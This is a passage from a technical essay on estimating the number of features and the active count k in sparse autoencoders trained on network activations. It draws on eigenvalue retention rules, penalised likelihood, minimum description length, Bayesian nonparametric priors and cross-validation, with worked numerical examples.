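(1 − √(p/N))² and (1 + √(p/N))²

The upper limit is the noise edge. For 20 items and 200 people, the lower limit is 0.47 and the upper limit is 1.73. A component with an eigenvalue of 1.5 would therefore pass Kaiser's rule even though noise alone can produce an eigenvalue that large. Horn's original example had 65 variables and 297 people, for which the edge is 2.15. Sixteen of its eigenvalues were above 1, but only nine were above those of random data.

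Braeken and van Assen compared the formula with parallel analysis on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10 items and 300 people. The average random eigenvalues were practically indistinguishable from the quantiles of the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, so parallel analysis in effect calculates this distribution by simulation.

Their other simulations show how the rules go wrong. These reuse the two-factor, eight-item questionnaire, but with loadings of only 0.4 and samples of 100 people. The table gives the three largest eigenvalues, each averaged over 2,000 simulations, along with the Marčenko–Pastur quantiles for data with no factors.

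| | First | Second | Third | Kaiser's rule keeps | Parallel analysis keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated factors | 1.71 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 3 | 2 |
| Two factors with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.94 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 3 | 1 |
| No factors | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.15 | | |

Kaiser's rule keeps a third component in both cases because sampling error raises its eigenvalue from 0.84 to above 1. Parallel analysis is right when the factors are uncorrelated but misses the second factor when they are correlated, because the first component absorbs most of what the factors share and leaves too little for the second to stand out. Even an unlimited sample would not help if the scales were short enough. For two factors with J items each, the second eigenvalue is above 1 only if the correlation between the factors is below (J − 1)/J, so with three items per factor, a correlation of 0.7 is too high.

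A weak factor can also disappear into the noise. In the standard model, with noise of variance 1, a factor separates from the noise only if it adds more than √(p/N) to the variance along its direction. For 20 items and 200 people, its population eigenvalue has to exceed 1.32. A factor with a population eigenvalue of 2 would produce a sample eigenvalue of about 2.2. If the population eigenvalue were only 1.2, the largest sample eigenvalue would be about 1.73, the same as without the factor.

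Dobriban proves that parallel analysis selects the factors above this threshold when there are many variables. The two main conditions are that the noise is independent between variables and that each factor loads on more than a few of them. The second condition was mild in a simulation with 300 variables and 500 observations, where loading on about six variables was enough.

Strong factors cause a different problem, which Dobriban calls shadowing. Shuffling turns a strong factor into strong noise, which raises the threshold that all the other factors must exceed. In a simulation with two factors, parallel analysis found both until the stronger was about four times as strong as the weaker, and consistently missed the weaker once the ratio was about six. In a layer where a few directions have very high variance, parallel analysis could miss many others for the same reason.

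For network activations, p is the dimension d and N is the number of tokens. With d = 2,304 and 500 million tokens, the noise edge is 1.004 and the threshold for a weak factor is 1.002. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller, but even if only one in a hundred counted, the edge would be 1.04. Parallel analysis therefore becomes Kaiser's rule, because its only advantage was that it allowed for sampling error, and here there is hardly any. Dobriban's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the number of variables to grow at least in proportion to the number of observations.

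The results of Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis also depend on the choice of axes. A questionnaire has a fixed list of items, but the numbers in an activation vector are coordinates, and for much of a language model's internal state one could rotate the axes, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. If the analyst uses the principal components as axes, the coordinates are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1, and neither rule detects any structure. With other axes, the same activations might give hundreds of components. To avoid this, the examples below skip the rescaling and compare the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix with their average, since neither depends on the axes.

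### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

These rules were designed to handle sampling error, which SAE researchers can ignore because they have enough data. Superposition is a problem even with unlimited data.

Suppose a network stores 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. The features have random directions, switch on independently and contribute equal variance. The covariance matrix has 100 eigenvalues, so no rule based on it can give a number above 100. The eigenvalues again follow the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, but with the number of features in place of the number of respondents. Divided by their average, they range from about 0.47 to 1.73, and about 47 are above 1.

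Kaiser's rule, and parallel analysis with a large sample, would therefore give 47 components, or about 49 with 10,000 features. The count is always just under half the number of dimensions, and we can't infer m or k from it. The scree test has no elbow to find, because the eigenvalues decline smoothly. By a rough calculation, Velicer's test would keep no components, since removing any of them makes the remaining correlations larger on average.

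Each of these 47 components is a blend of many feature directions, not a single feature, and small changes in the data would produce a different blend.

The spread of the eigenvalues is more informative than the count. In this example their variance is d/m, or 0.1, so an analyst who knew that the features had random directions and equal variances could calculate that there are 1,000 of them. If the features' variances are unequal, the formula gives an effective number of features, equal to the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. This has the same form as Lopes's measure of sparsity and gives little weight to weak features. But features in a trained network probably don't have random directions, and correlations between features would also widen the spread. Even when this method works, it estimates m and gives no information about k.

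### Rare and strong, or common and weak

The covariance matrix cannot reveal k because it confuses how often a feature is active with how strong it is. Suppose that a feature is active with probability q and always has strength s when it is. Its variance is

q(1 − q)s²

A feature that is active 1 per cent of the time at a strength of 10 has a variance of 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99. One that is active 10 per cent of the time at a strength of 3.32 has a variance of 0.09 × 11 = 0.99. If the 1,000 features from the previous example keep their directions and all have either the first pair of values or the second, the covariance matrix is the same in both cases. Its eigenvalues are therefore the same too, and each of the four rules gives the same estimate for both. But the true L0 is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in the first case and 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 in the second.

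For any activation probability between 0 and 1, there is an activation strength that gives a variance of 0.99, so this covariance matrix is compatible with almost any L0 up to 1,000. It is also compatible with 1,000 normally distributed factors that are never zero, as in the classical factor model.

The average activations do differ between the two cases. A feature contributes q × s times its direction to the average activation vector, which is 0.1 times its direction in the first case and 0.33 times in the second. We could use this to tell the cases apart if we knew what the activations would be with every feature off. In a real network we don't know this offset, and an SAE has to learn it as its vector b, so any difference in the averages could equally come from a different offset.

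The three arrows in two dimensions give an even simpler case when they have equal lengths. If each data point is a single arrow, the points are A, B and C. If each point is the sum of two arrows, the points are −C, −A and −B. Both sets have the same average and covariance matrix, so even knowing the offset would not help determine whether k is 1, as in the first set, or 2, as in the second.

### No measurement noise, and perhaps no gap

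In a questionnaire, the eigenvalues below the edge have a clear interpretation. People answer carelessly or misread an item, and they would answer differently tomorrow, so some of the variation is error and a good rule discards it. Running a network twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. The variation in a weak direction is therefore something that the network computed, and a small eigenvalue is no evidence that the direction is unimportant. (Psychologists have a milder version of this problem with minor factors, which are real but too small to be worth reporting.)

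Parallel analysis can still be run on such data, but it only tests whether the coordinates are correlated, which is not in doubt. It compares the observed eigenvalues with those of shuffled activations, which show what the eigenvalues would be if the coordinates were unrelated.

A cutoff could still make sense if a gap in the spectrum clearly separated a group of large eigenvalues from the rest. Rohe and Zeng relied on such a gap in their newspaper data, but a network's spectrum need not have one. If the eigenvalues of a layer with 2,304 dimensions fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Kaiser's rule, applied relative to the average eigenvalue, would keep 276 of them. If they fell off in proportion to 1/√rank instead, the rule would keep 593. Neither spectrum has a gap at the cutoff, so the number kept reflects only how steeply the eigenvalues decline.

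Even a clear gap in the eigenvalues would only show how many dimensions have high variance. If a network stored 500 features in a 50-dimensional subspace and the other dimensions had almost no variance, the gap would come after the 50th eigenvalue.

### Retention rules on text embeddings

Psychologists have recently applied the same rules to the output of neural networks. An embedding model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) present software that runs a factor analysis on the embeddings of questionnaire items, without any respondents. It computes the cosine similarity between each pair of items and treats the resulting table as a correlation matrix.

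Yanitski and Westbury's main example uses an embedding model with 4,096 dimensions and 50 statements written to measure five personality traits. The retention criteria tied between five and six factors, and the software's tie-breaking rule chose five. They compared these with the factors in the answers of 874,434 people. Three factors corresponded mainly to single traits. The other two mixed most of the extraversion statements with half of the agreeableness statements, perhaps because both describe warmth and sociability. Similarity to the closest human factor ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness, where 1 means identical.

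Five is a sensible count of the groups among the 50 statements. The similarity table has 50 rows, so it could not have given more than 50 factors, whatever the embedding model represents. The count also depends on which statements are in the list. When the software cut the questionnaire to 25 items, five for each trait, parallel analysis kept only three factors. Part of the reason may be that even unrelated sentences have fairly similar embeddings, as Yanitski and Westbury note. This produces a large first eigenvalue, and *Comparison of three computational procedures for solving the number of factors problem* cites two studies in which parallel analysis found too few factors when the first eigenvalue was large.

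In one respect, this approach is closer to an SAE than ordinary factor analysis is, because its items are the network's inputs and each item's row of loadings describes which factors that input draws on. Counting the large loadings in each row would give something like a k for each sentence. But the count would depend on the rotation, the cutoff for a large loading and the number of factors already chosen. Most analysts also rotate towards simple structure, which favours solutions where this count is close to 1.

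### What fourth moments recover

The eigenvalue rules use only the variances and covariances of the activations. In 100 dimensions there are 5,050 distinct variances and covariances, while describing 1,000 feature directions and their strengths takes about 100,000 numbers. The fourth moments, which are averages of products of four coordinates, provide about 4.4 million more numbers and are sensitive to sparsity.

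The usual summary is excess kurtosis. For a variable with its mean subtracted, this is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and large for a variable that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. For a feature that is active with probability q at a fixed strength,

excess kurtosis = 1/(q(1 − q)) − 6

This is 95 for the feature active 1 per cent of the time and 5.1 for the one active 10 per cent of the time. The strength s cancels out, so kurtosis can tell the two features apart even when their variances are the same. Kurtosis is also closely related to the property that lets Varimax find sparse factors in Rohe and Zeng's work.

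However, superposition prevents us from measuring a feature's kurtosis directly. Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction also picks up small amounts of the 999 others. Each contributes about a hundredth of its own variance, so together they contribute about ten times as much as the feature itself. Sums of many independent quantities are close to normal, so most of the kurtosis disappears.

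| | Rare and strong | Common and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Strength when active | 10 | 3.32 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| True L0 with 1,000 features | 10 | 100 |
| Excess kurtosis of one feature | 95 | 5.1 |
| Excess kurtosis after projection onto its direction | about 1.0 | about 0.05 |
| Excess kurtosis in a random direction | about 0.28 | about 0.015 |

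These values are small but measurable. With a million independent activations, the standard error of an estimate near zero is about 0.005, and with 500 million it is about 0.0002. The two cases are easy to tell apart with that much data, even though their eigenvalues are identical.

The last row of the table is the most useful for estimating k, because it doesn't require knowing the feature directions. When features are rare, independent and equally strong, the excess kurtosis in a random direction is approximately 3/L0. In the first case this gives 3/0.28, or about 11, which is close to the true value of 10. In the second case it gives about 200 instead of 100, because a feature active a tenth of the time is no longer very rare, but this is still much better than the estimate from any of the eigenvalue rules.

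The weakest assumption is that a feature has the same strength whenever it is active. Suppose instead that its strength when active follows an exponential distribution. If it is active 6 per cent of the time, its excess kurtosis is about 97, almost the same as for a fixed-strength feature that is active 1 per cent of the time. A thousand such features would have a true L0 of 60, but assuming fixed strengths would give an estimate of 10. Kurtosis therefore removes the effect of a feature's average strength, but it can't distinguish how often the feature is active from how much its strength varies. Sixth and higher moments might do so, but they are harder to estimate and superposition weakens them further.

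Features that tend to occur together also make the estimate of L0 too low. They make the number of active features vary more from one input to the next, which raises the kurtosis.

Activation vectors may also vary in length for reasons unrelated to sparsity. For example, suppose activations are normally distributed, with no sparse features, and each vector is multiplied by a random scale. If the square of that scale has a standard deviation of about 31 per cent of its average, the excess kurtosis is 0.28 in every direction, and the formula again gives an L0 of about 11. Rescaling every vector to the same length would remove this effect, but it would also remove some of the evidence about k, because inputs with more active features tend to have longer vectors.

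## Penalties, description length and priors on the count

Statisticians also choose between models by scoring each on its fit minus a penalty for complexity. Fit alone always favours the larger model, because an extra factor never worsens the fit to the data already in hand. The estimated count therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on what it applies to. A penalty on the number of directions affects r or m, but estimating k requires a penalty on each active latent of each input.

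### Penalties on parameters

The two best-known scores are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), both from the 1970s:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2 × (number of parameters)

BIC = −2 ln L + ln N × (number of parameters)

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model, and N is the number of observations. Each criterion selects the model with the lowest score. In the eight-item questionnaire, a third factor adds six free parameters (eight loadings, minus two that rotation makes redundant). With 100 respondents, −2 ln L must fall by more than 12 for AIC to select three factors, and by more than about 28 for BIC.

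AIC and BIC both take their noise model from the likelihood, which in factor analysis usually means normal noise that is independent between items. Both also assume independent observations and a sample much larger than the number of parameters. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data, and can keep too many factors even in a large sample. BIC approximates the posterior probability of each model. For well-behaved models, it finds the right one as the sample grows, if that model is among the candidates.

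Economists often have about as many variables as dates, which breaks the assumption about sample size. In 2002, Jushan Bai and Serena Ng published criteria for this case. One of them chooses the r that minimises

ln V(r) + r × (d + N)/(dN) × ln(dN/(d + N))

where V(r) is the average squared residual after removing r principal components. They proved that it finds the right number as d and N both grow. The noise can be mildly correlated across variables and dates, but every factor has to affect a large share of the variables.

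None of these penalties helps much in choosing the count with SAE-sized data. For d = 2,304 and 500 million tokens, another factor has about 2,300 loadings and adds about 46,000 to BIC. That is less than 0.0001 per token, so almost any factor with a real effect passes. The Bai–Ng penalty stays above zero however many tokens there are, because d is fixed, but superposition violates its assumptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, with unlimited data, each component adds 0.046 to the penalty, while the largest removes only 1.7 per cent of the variance. The criterion therefore keeps no components if the analyst considers at most 50, but it keeps all 99 if the analyst considers up to 99, because ln V(r) falls steeply as the residual approaches zero.

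These criteria also don't account for k. The likelihood of a factor model averages over the respondents' scores, so only the loadings count as parameters. But an SAE has a new code for every token. At k = 50, 500 million tokens need 25 billion active latent values, compared with 75 million numbers in a dictionary of 32,768 directions. If each active value carries a penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it doesn't become negligible in a larger sample. Such a penalty can also separate the two cases that had identical eigenvalues, with a true L0 of 10 and 100, because the second needs ten times as many active values.

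### The description length of one activation

The minimum description length (MDL) principle provides a penalty of this kind. Under MDL, a model is a way to compress data, and the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete message. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P, so choosing a code also means choosing a probability model.

Suppose a sender and a receiver share an SAE's decoder, and the sender wants to transmit an activation. The message has to state which latents are active, what their values are, and what the SAE got wrong. With B bits per value, its length is about

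log₂ C(m, k) + kB + (d/2) log₂(σ²/D)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. The last term holds if the residual is normally distributed with variance σ² in each coordinate and the receiver tolerates a squared error of D per coordinate. If σ² is below D, the sender needs no bits for the residual. If k varies between inputs, the sender also needs about log₂ m bits to state it.

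For an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations with 2,304 dimensions, at 8 bits per value, the code takes the following number of bits:

| | k = 50 | k = 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 536 | 1,754 | 1,218 |
| Their values | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Total before the residual | 936 | 3,354 | 2,418 |

Moving from 50 to 200 active latents adds about 2,418 bits per token to the description length. The residual has 2,304 coordinates, so halving its variance removes 1,152 bits. To offset the added bits, the residual variance has to fall by a factor of 2^(2,418/1,152), or about 4.3.

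The same arithmetic gives a stopping rule for a single input. At k = 50, one more latent takes 17.3 bits to encode, so it is worth adding only if it removes at least 1.0 per cent of the residual variance. At k = 200 the threshold is 0.9 per cent.

### Precision decides the answer

The choice of B and D can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SAE with k = 50 leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained and the one with k = 200 leaves 5 per cent.

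| Bits per value | Error tolerated, as a share of variance | Extra cost of k = 200 | Saving on the residual | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% or less | 2,418 | 2,675 | k = 200 |
| 16 | 5% or less | 3,618 | 2,675 | k = 50 |
| 8 | 10% | 2,418 | 1,523 | k = 50 |
| 4 | 10% | 1,818 | 1,523 | k = 50 |
| 8 | 25% or more | 2,418 | 0 | k = 50 |

The number of bits per value is easier to choose than the error tolerance, because one can use the fewest bits that don't noticeably worsen the reconstruction. Activations have no measurement error that would set a natural tolerance. The most defensible choice is probably to tolerate any error that leaves the network's output almost unchanged, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

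Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, worked out a complete code of this kind for small patches of images. Their message encodes the number of active directions, which ones they are, their signs at one bit each, their sizes, the residual and the dictionary. Each patch has its own code, so the best k can differ from patch to patch. They fixed the step between coefficient values at 16, after finding that smaller steps brought no practical benefit, and treated the variance of the camera noise as known, although they describe the result as parameter-free.

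They also modelled the residual as the sum of random noise and a systematic part that the sparse model fails to capture. In a network, all of the residual is systematic apart from rounding error, and it may well have structure that a better code could exploit. The normal code above would then overstate the number of bits needed to encode a large residual, which would bias the comparison towards a high k.

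Their code for the dictionary uses about ½ log₂ N bits per number. For the SAE above and 500 million tokens, this is roughly 2 bits per token, which is negligible. A larger dictionary lengthens the description mainly because identifying each active latent takes more bits, about one more each time m doubles.

### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the minimum description length principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They set a tolerance for the loss, which can be the reconstruction error or how much worse the language model's predictions become when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. They then trained SAEs that met the tolerance, rounded the latent values as coarsely as it allowed, and summed the entropies of each latent's rounded values. They chose the SAE with the smallest total.

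*Interpretability as Compression* motivates this with arithmetic on GPT-2, using the upper bound k(B + log₂ m). An existing SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value, while sending the 768 raw numbers takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active latent, but the paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits. In a reply under the forum version, the team explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to identify the entry by 7. The paper's formula adds the 7 instead, giving 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs but by a much smaller margin.

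They also acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance while the alternatives are exact. By a rough calculation with the normal residual code, sending the SAE's reconstruction error takes about 1,470 fewer bits than sending the raw numbers. The SAE's code takes 1,405 bits, so the net saving is only about 65 bits. Listing the active latents more efficiently shortens the code to about 1,100 bits. The complete message is then about 7 per cent shorter than the raw activation, so most of the apparent compression comes from not transmitting the error.

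They trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, rather than on a language model's activations. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 and used about 5 bits per value. They show the best combination of width and L0 as the low point of a curve, without stating either number. The latents of that SAE look like pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 learned small fragments, and wider ones with a lower L0 learned something close to whole digits. This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit, but the experiment covered only one small dataset and one tolerance.

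Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose an L0 at a given width, because all the SAEs it compares need nearly equal reconstruction. *Interpretability as Compression* sets a slightly looser condition, requiring only a loss below the tolerance, so the method would return an L0 at a fixed width. But at a fixed width, a lower L0 normally means a shorter code and a larger error, so the method would return roughly the lowest L0 that meets the tolerance. The objection is therefore right in substance, because the tolerance determines the L0. On MNIST, description length could guide the choice only because width and L0 varied together along a line of equal error.

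The objection doesn't apply to every use of description length. Ramírez and Sapiro's message includes the residual, so its length can be used to compare SAEs of the same width with different errors, but the result depends on the residual code and its precision, as in the table above.

### Short codes and mixed features

Even with an agreed precision, the shortest message need not use the network's own features. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example with two on/off features, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option has a lower L0 because it never uses two latents at once.

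If A and B are independent and each active 10 per cent of the time, the two-latent code takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-latent code takes 0.954, so MDL correctly selects two latents. Minimising L0 would select three. But if A and B are active together on 8 per cent of inputs, the three-latent code takes only 0.685 bits, and MDL also selects three. This happens because the code describes each latent separately. A code that described B differently depending on whether A was active would take 0.680 bits with two latents, removing the incentive to merge. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose hierarchical codes of this kind for features such as "animal" and "bird".

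A related problem arises when k is too low. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse a simplified model in which feature directions are perpendicular and every active feature has a strength of 1. If each latent matches a single feature, they show that

k + expected squared error = true L0

With a true L0 of 11 and k = 5, for example, the error would be 6. An SAE can have a lower error at the same k by combining features that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this effect in a synthetic model with the same true L0. At k = 5, an SAE with the correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed features had 2.73. The two codes take about the same number of bits, so minimising description length would select the mixed SAE.

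MDL does better when comparing different values of k. That synthetic model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, so going from 5 to 11 active latents adds about 62 bits at 8 bits per value, which a 2.4-fold fall in residual variance would offset. The SAE trained at k = 11 learned the true features, so the actual fall should be much larger. Minimising description length would then probably give the right count here if the tolerance is small. However, the error drops sharply at the true L0 because the synthetic activations are exact sums of a few directions, and in a language model it might decline smoothly.

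### Priors that infer both counts

A Bayesian model replaces the code with a prior. In a spike-and-slab prior, each latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise takes a value from a broad distribution. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive the resulting penalty for groups of directions. For single directions, with strengths spread evenly between −R and R and noise of variance σ², the most probable code minimises

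½‖x − Da‖² + λ × (number of active latents), where λ = σ² ln(2R(1 − ρ)/ρ)

This is a penalty on each input's k, and its strength depends on the assumed noise and the assumed rarity of features. It also depends on an implicit choice of precision. The formula compares the probability of an exact zero with a density over continuous values, so the result changes with the units of R. Dividing the range into steps of size δ replaces 2R with 2R/δ. With 256 steps and ρ = 50/32,768, λ is about 12σ², which is the earlier figure of 17.3 bits converted to nats and multiplied by σ².

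The Indian buffet process removes the need to fix m and gives every latent its own activation probability. *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (2024) explains it with the usual metaphor of customers as observations and dishes as features. The first customer takes a Poisson-distributed number of dishes with mean α. Customer i takes each previously tried dish with probability equal to the number of previous takers divided by i, then tries a Poisson-distributed number of new dishes with mean α/i. Each customer takes α dishes on average, so α is the prior's expected k, and m is the number of distinct dishes tried by all customers.

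This prior ties the total number of features to the average number active, α. After N customers, the expected number of dishes is about α(ln N + 0.58). If α = 34 and N is 500 million, this gives about 700 features, whereas SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features with the same average number active. Data can override the prior, and a version with a second parameter loosens the link, but the basic process poorly describes a network with many rare features.

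Beta-process factor analysis, which John Paisley and Lawrence Carin introduced in 2009, uses this prior to learn a dictionary. Each observation has a row of on/off switches, one per direction, and the algorithm infers the switches together with the directions, strengths and noise variance. Unlike the classical factor model, this model produces a k for each observation. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the model has no mechanism for detecting that two nearly identical directions are redundant. If it learned a feature twice, m would be too high, and k would also be too high whenever both copies were active.

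Recent SAEs borrow parts of this approach, but mostly keep a sparsity setting. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a probabilistic encoder with TopK, so the trainer still picks k. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a spike-and-slab prior, though not on language-model activations, and notes that someone has to choose ρ. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k for each input from a linear estimate of the text's complexity, within a minimum and maximum that the trainer chooses. This way of setting k isn't Bayesian.

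Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn a distribution for each latent value, have a more basic problem. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that a standard VAE with a linear decoder must use the same set of latents for every input. This is because, in a linear model with normal noise, how much an activation reveals about a latent depends on the decoder and the noise, not on the activation itself. Such a VAE can prune its dictionary, and so estimate something like m, but it cannot estimate a k that varies with the input.

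Approximate Bayesian inference hasn't yet produced better latents either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares BatchTopK with a mean-field SAE that infers each code in 20 steps. With 16,000 latents, probes that predicted a labelled concept from five latents were right 80.1 per cent of the time for the mean-field SAE and 81.4 per cent for BatchTopK, which had a target L0 of 400.

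### Miscounting with unlimited data

In Dirichlet process mixtures, a popular class of models, the posterior does not settle on the true number of clusters, even with unlimited data. These models assign each observation to one cluster and let the number of clusters grow with the data. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), Miller and Harrison apply one to data from a single normal distribution, using normal clusters with the correct variance. The posterior probability of one cluster, the correct count, goes to 0 as the data accumulate. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), they prove that the posterior also fails to concentrate on the true number for a much wider class of mixtures.

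Moving a single observation into a cluster of its own shows the cause. With N observations and a concentration parameter α, the prior odds of this arrangement against one big cluster are α/(N − 1). Any of the N observations could be the one moved, so the total prior odds of having one stray observation are about α, however large N is. The likelihood doesn't offset these odds, because the average likelihood ratio for such a split is about 1. If α has its own prior and is inferred from the data, the estimated number of clusters can be consistent in some cases.

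A finite mixture with a prior on the number of components avoids this problem if the components have the right shape. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that its posterior then concentrates on the true number, according to *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020). Cai and colleagues prove that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow. Suppose the data form one slightly skewed hump and the model uses normal components. Two or three components fit better than one, and more data reveal smaller discrepancies that additional components can remove. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) warns that in practice we usually can't expect the assumed family to contain the true components.

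These theorems all concern mixtures, in which each observation belongs to exactly one component. In SAE terms, k is always 1 and the unknown count is m. The theorems don't cover the Indian buffet process or beta-process dictionary learning, where an observation can have many features.

If the first problem carried over, it would probably matter much less for k than for m. Under the Indian buffet process, the expected number of features that appear in only one observation is α, regardless of N. That could add dozens of spurious features to m, but only α/N to the average k.

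The problem of wrong shapes is more worrying, because an SAE will represent a feature that isn't a fixed direction as several features, and more data won't help. Fel and colleagues tested this on synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other curved shapes. Models that selected whole groups of directions recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent because it split the shapes across several latents. In DINOv3, a vision model, they found that groups of directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and that the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. If language models are similar, the number of active directions could be several times the number of active concepts.

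## Reconstruction error and held-out data

Statisticians often use cross-validation to choose between models without an explicit penalty for complexity. They fit each model to part of the data and measure its error on the rest. A model that is too simple misses real structure, and one that is too complex fits the noise in its training data, so both do worse on new data than a model in between. Cross-validation would be easy to apply to the choice of k, because SAE researchers already measure reconstruction error, but the usual way of holding out data can't detect that k is too high. When k is too low, minimising the error selects the wrong directions.

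### Why held-out rows are not enough

In regression, the analyst predicts each held-out respondent's outcome from that respondent's other measurements, but PCA has no separate outcome to predict. Instead, the analyst finds the components from some respondents and uses them to reconstruct the other respondents' answers. But calculating a held-out respondent's component scores requires the same answers that the analyst is trying to reconstruct.

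Suppose a held-out respondent's two answers are 3 and 4 points above average, and the first component is the first answer. One component reconstructs the answers as 3 and 0, with a squared error of 16. Two components reconstruct them perfectly, and would even if they were pure noise. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) points out that the error on held-out rows falls with every added component, whatever the true model is. *Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score* (2019) gives this as the main reason to hold out individual entries of the table rather than whole rows.

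Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hold out some rows and some columns together. This divides the table into four blocks. A contains the held-out respondents' answers to the held-out items, and B contains their answers to the other items. C and D contain the remaining respondents' answers to the same two sets of items. The prediction for A is

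Â = B D_k⁺ C

where D_k is the best approximation to D with k components and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one. In effect, the analyst uses the remaining respondents to learn how the held-out items depend on the first k components of the other items, then applies this to the held-out respondents. The answers in A play no part in their own prediction. The analyst repeats this until every cell has been in A once, and chooses the k with the smallest total squared error.

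If each block is a single number, with B = 3, C = 4 and D = 2, the prediction for A is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the whole table and D both have rank k. If the table is pure noise, adding a component makes the prediction worse on average, but the row-only method doesn't show this.

Their simulations also show that the best k for prediction can differ from the true count. They generated 1,000-by-1,000 tables from 50 equally strong components plus noise. When signal and noise had the same total variance, holding out half the rows and half the columns gave 50 components in all ten simulations. When the signal had a tenth of the noise's variance, the same method gave none. Using none was best for recovering the signal, because the estimated components were so noisy that including any of them increased the error. Holding out a fifth of the rows and columns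 gave 42.6 components on average, much closer to the true count, but with larger errors.

Bi-cross-validation doesn't solve the problem of superposition, because it counts linear dimensions, as the eigenvalue rules do, and gives no information about k. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, suppose 50 of the coordinates are held out. With unlimited tokens there is no estimation error, so another component can only improve the prediction. The method therefore keeps all 50 available components, although they explain only about 5 per cent of the variance in the held-out coordinates.

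### Held-out tokens and held-out coordinates

An SAE receives the whole activation vector it has to reconstruct, on held-out tokens as well as training tokens. For a given dictionary, increasing the number of active latents, k, can't worsen the best possible reconstruction of any token. Error on held-out tokens can therefore show that training has overfitted the dictionary, but not that k is too high. Held-out rows in PCA have the same weakness.

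There is also little overfitting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B activations from 500 million tokens. Each SAE has about 151 million encoder and decoder weights, and the training data contain about 1.15 trillion activation values, or 7,600 per weight. If training uses each token only once, the error on each new batch is already measured on unseen data.

Papers differ in whether they measure reconstruction on held-out data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports explained variance on the data it used to fit its dictionaries, while *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports the error on validation data. With hundreds of millions of training tokens, the choice should matter mainly for very rare latents. A latent active on one token in ten million would have only about 50 training examples, which is few for learning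 a direction in 2,304 dimensions.

Holding out coordinates is more promising. *Cross Validation in Compressive Sensing and its Application of OMP-CV Algorithm* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyses a way to do this in compressed sensing, where the dictionary is known. The method sets aside some of a signal's measurements and uses orthogonal matching pursuit to build up a code from the rest. At each step, it uses the code to predict the held-out measurements, and it finally keeps the code with the smallest prediction error. The error on the measurements used for fitting keeps falling as the code grows, but the held-out error starts to rise once the code begins to fit noise. The held-out error also closely follows the true error in the recovered signal.

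Few measurements need to be held out to compare codes. Ward (2008), in *Compressed Sensing with Cross Validation*, proves that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of codes, provided that the held-out measurements were not used to fit them. For an activation with 2,304 coordinates, one could hold out 230. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, which assumes random normal measurements, the estimated squared error for a single token would have a relative standard deviation of about 9 per cent. Averaging over many tokens would reduce it.

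Hiding too many coordinates would make the sparse code impossible to find. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the earlier typical-case formula allows about 22 active features. Hiding 10 coordinates lowers this to about 19, and hiding 50 lowers it to about 8.

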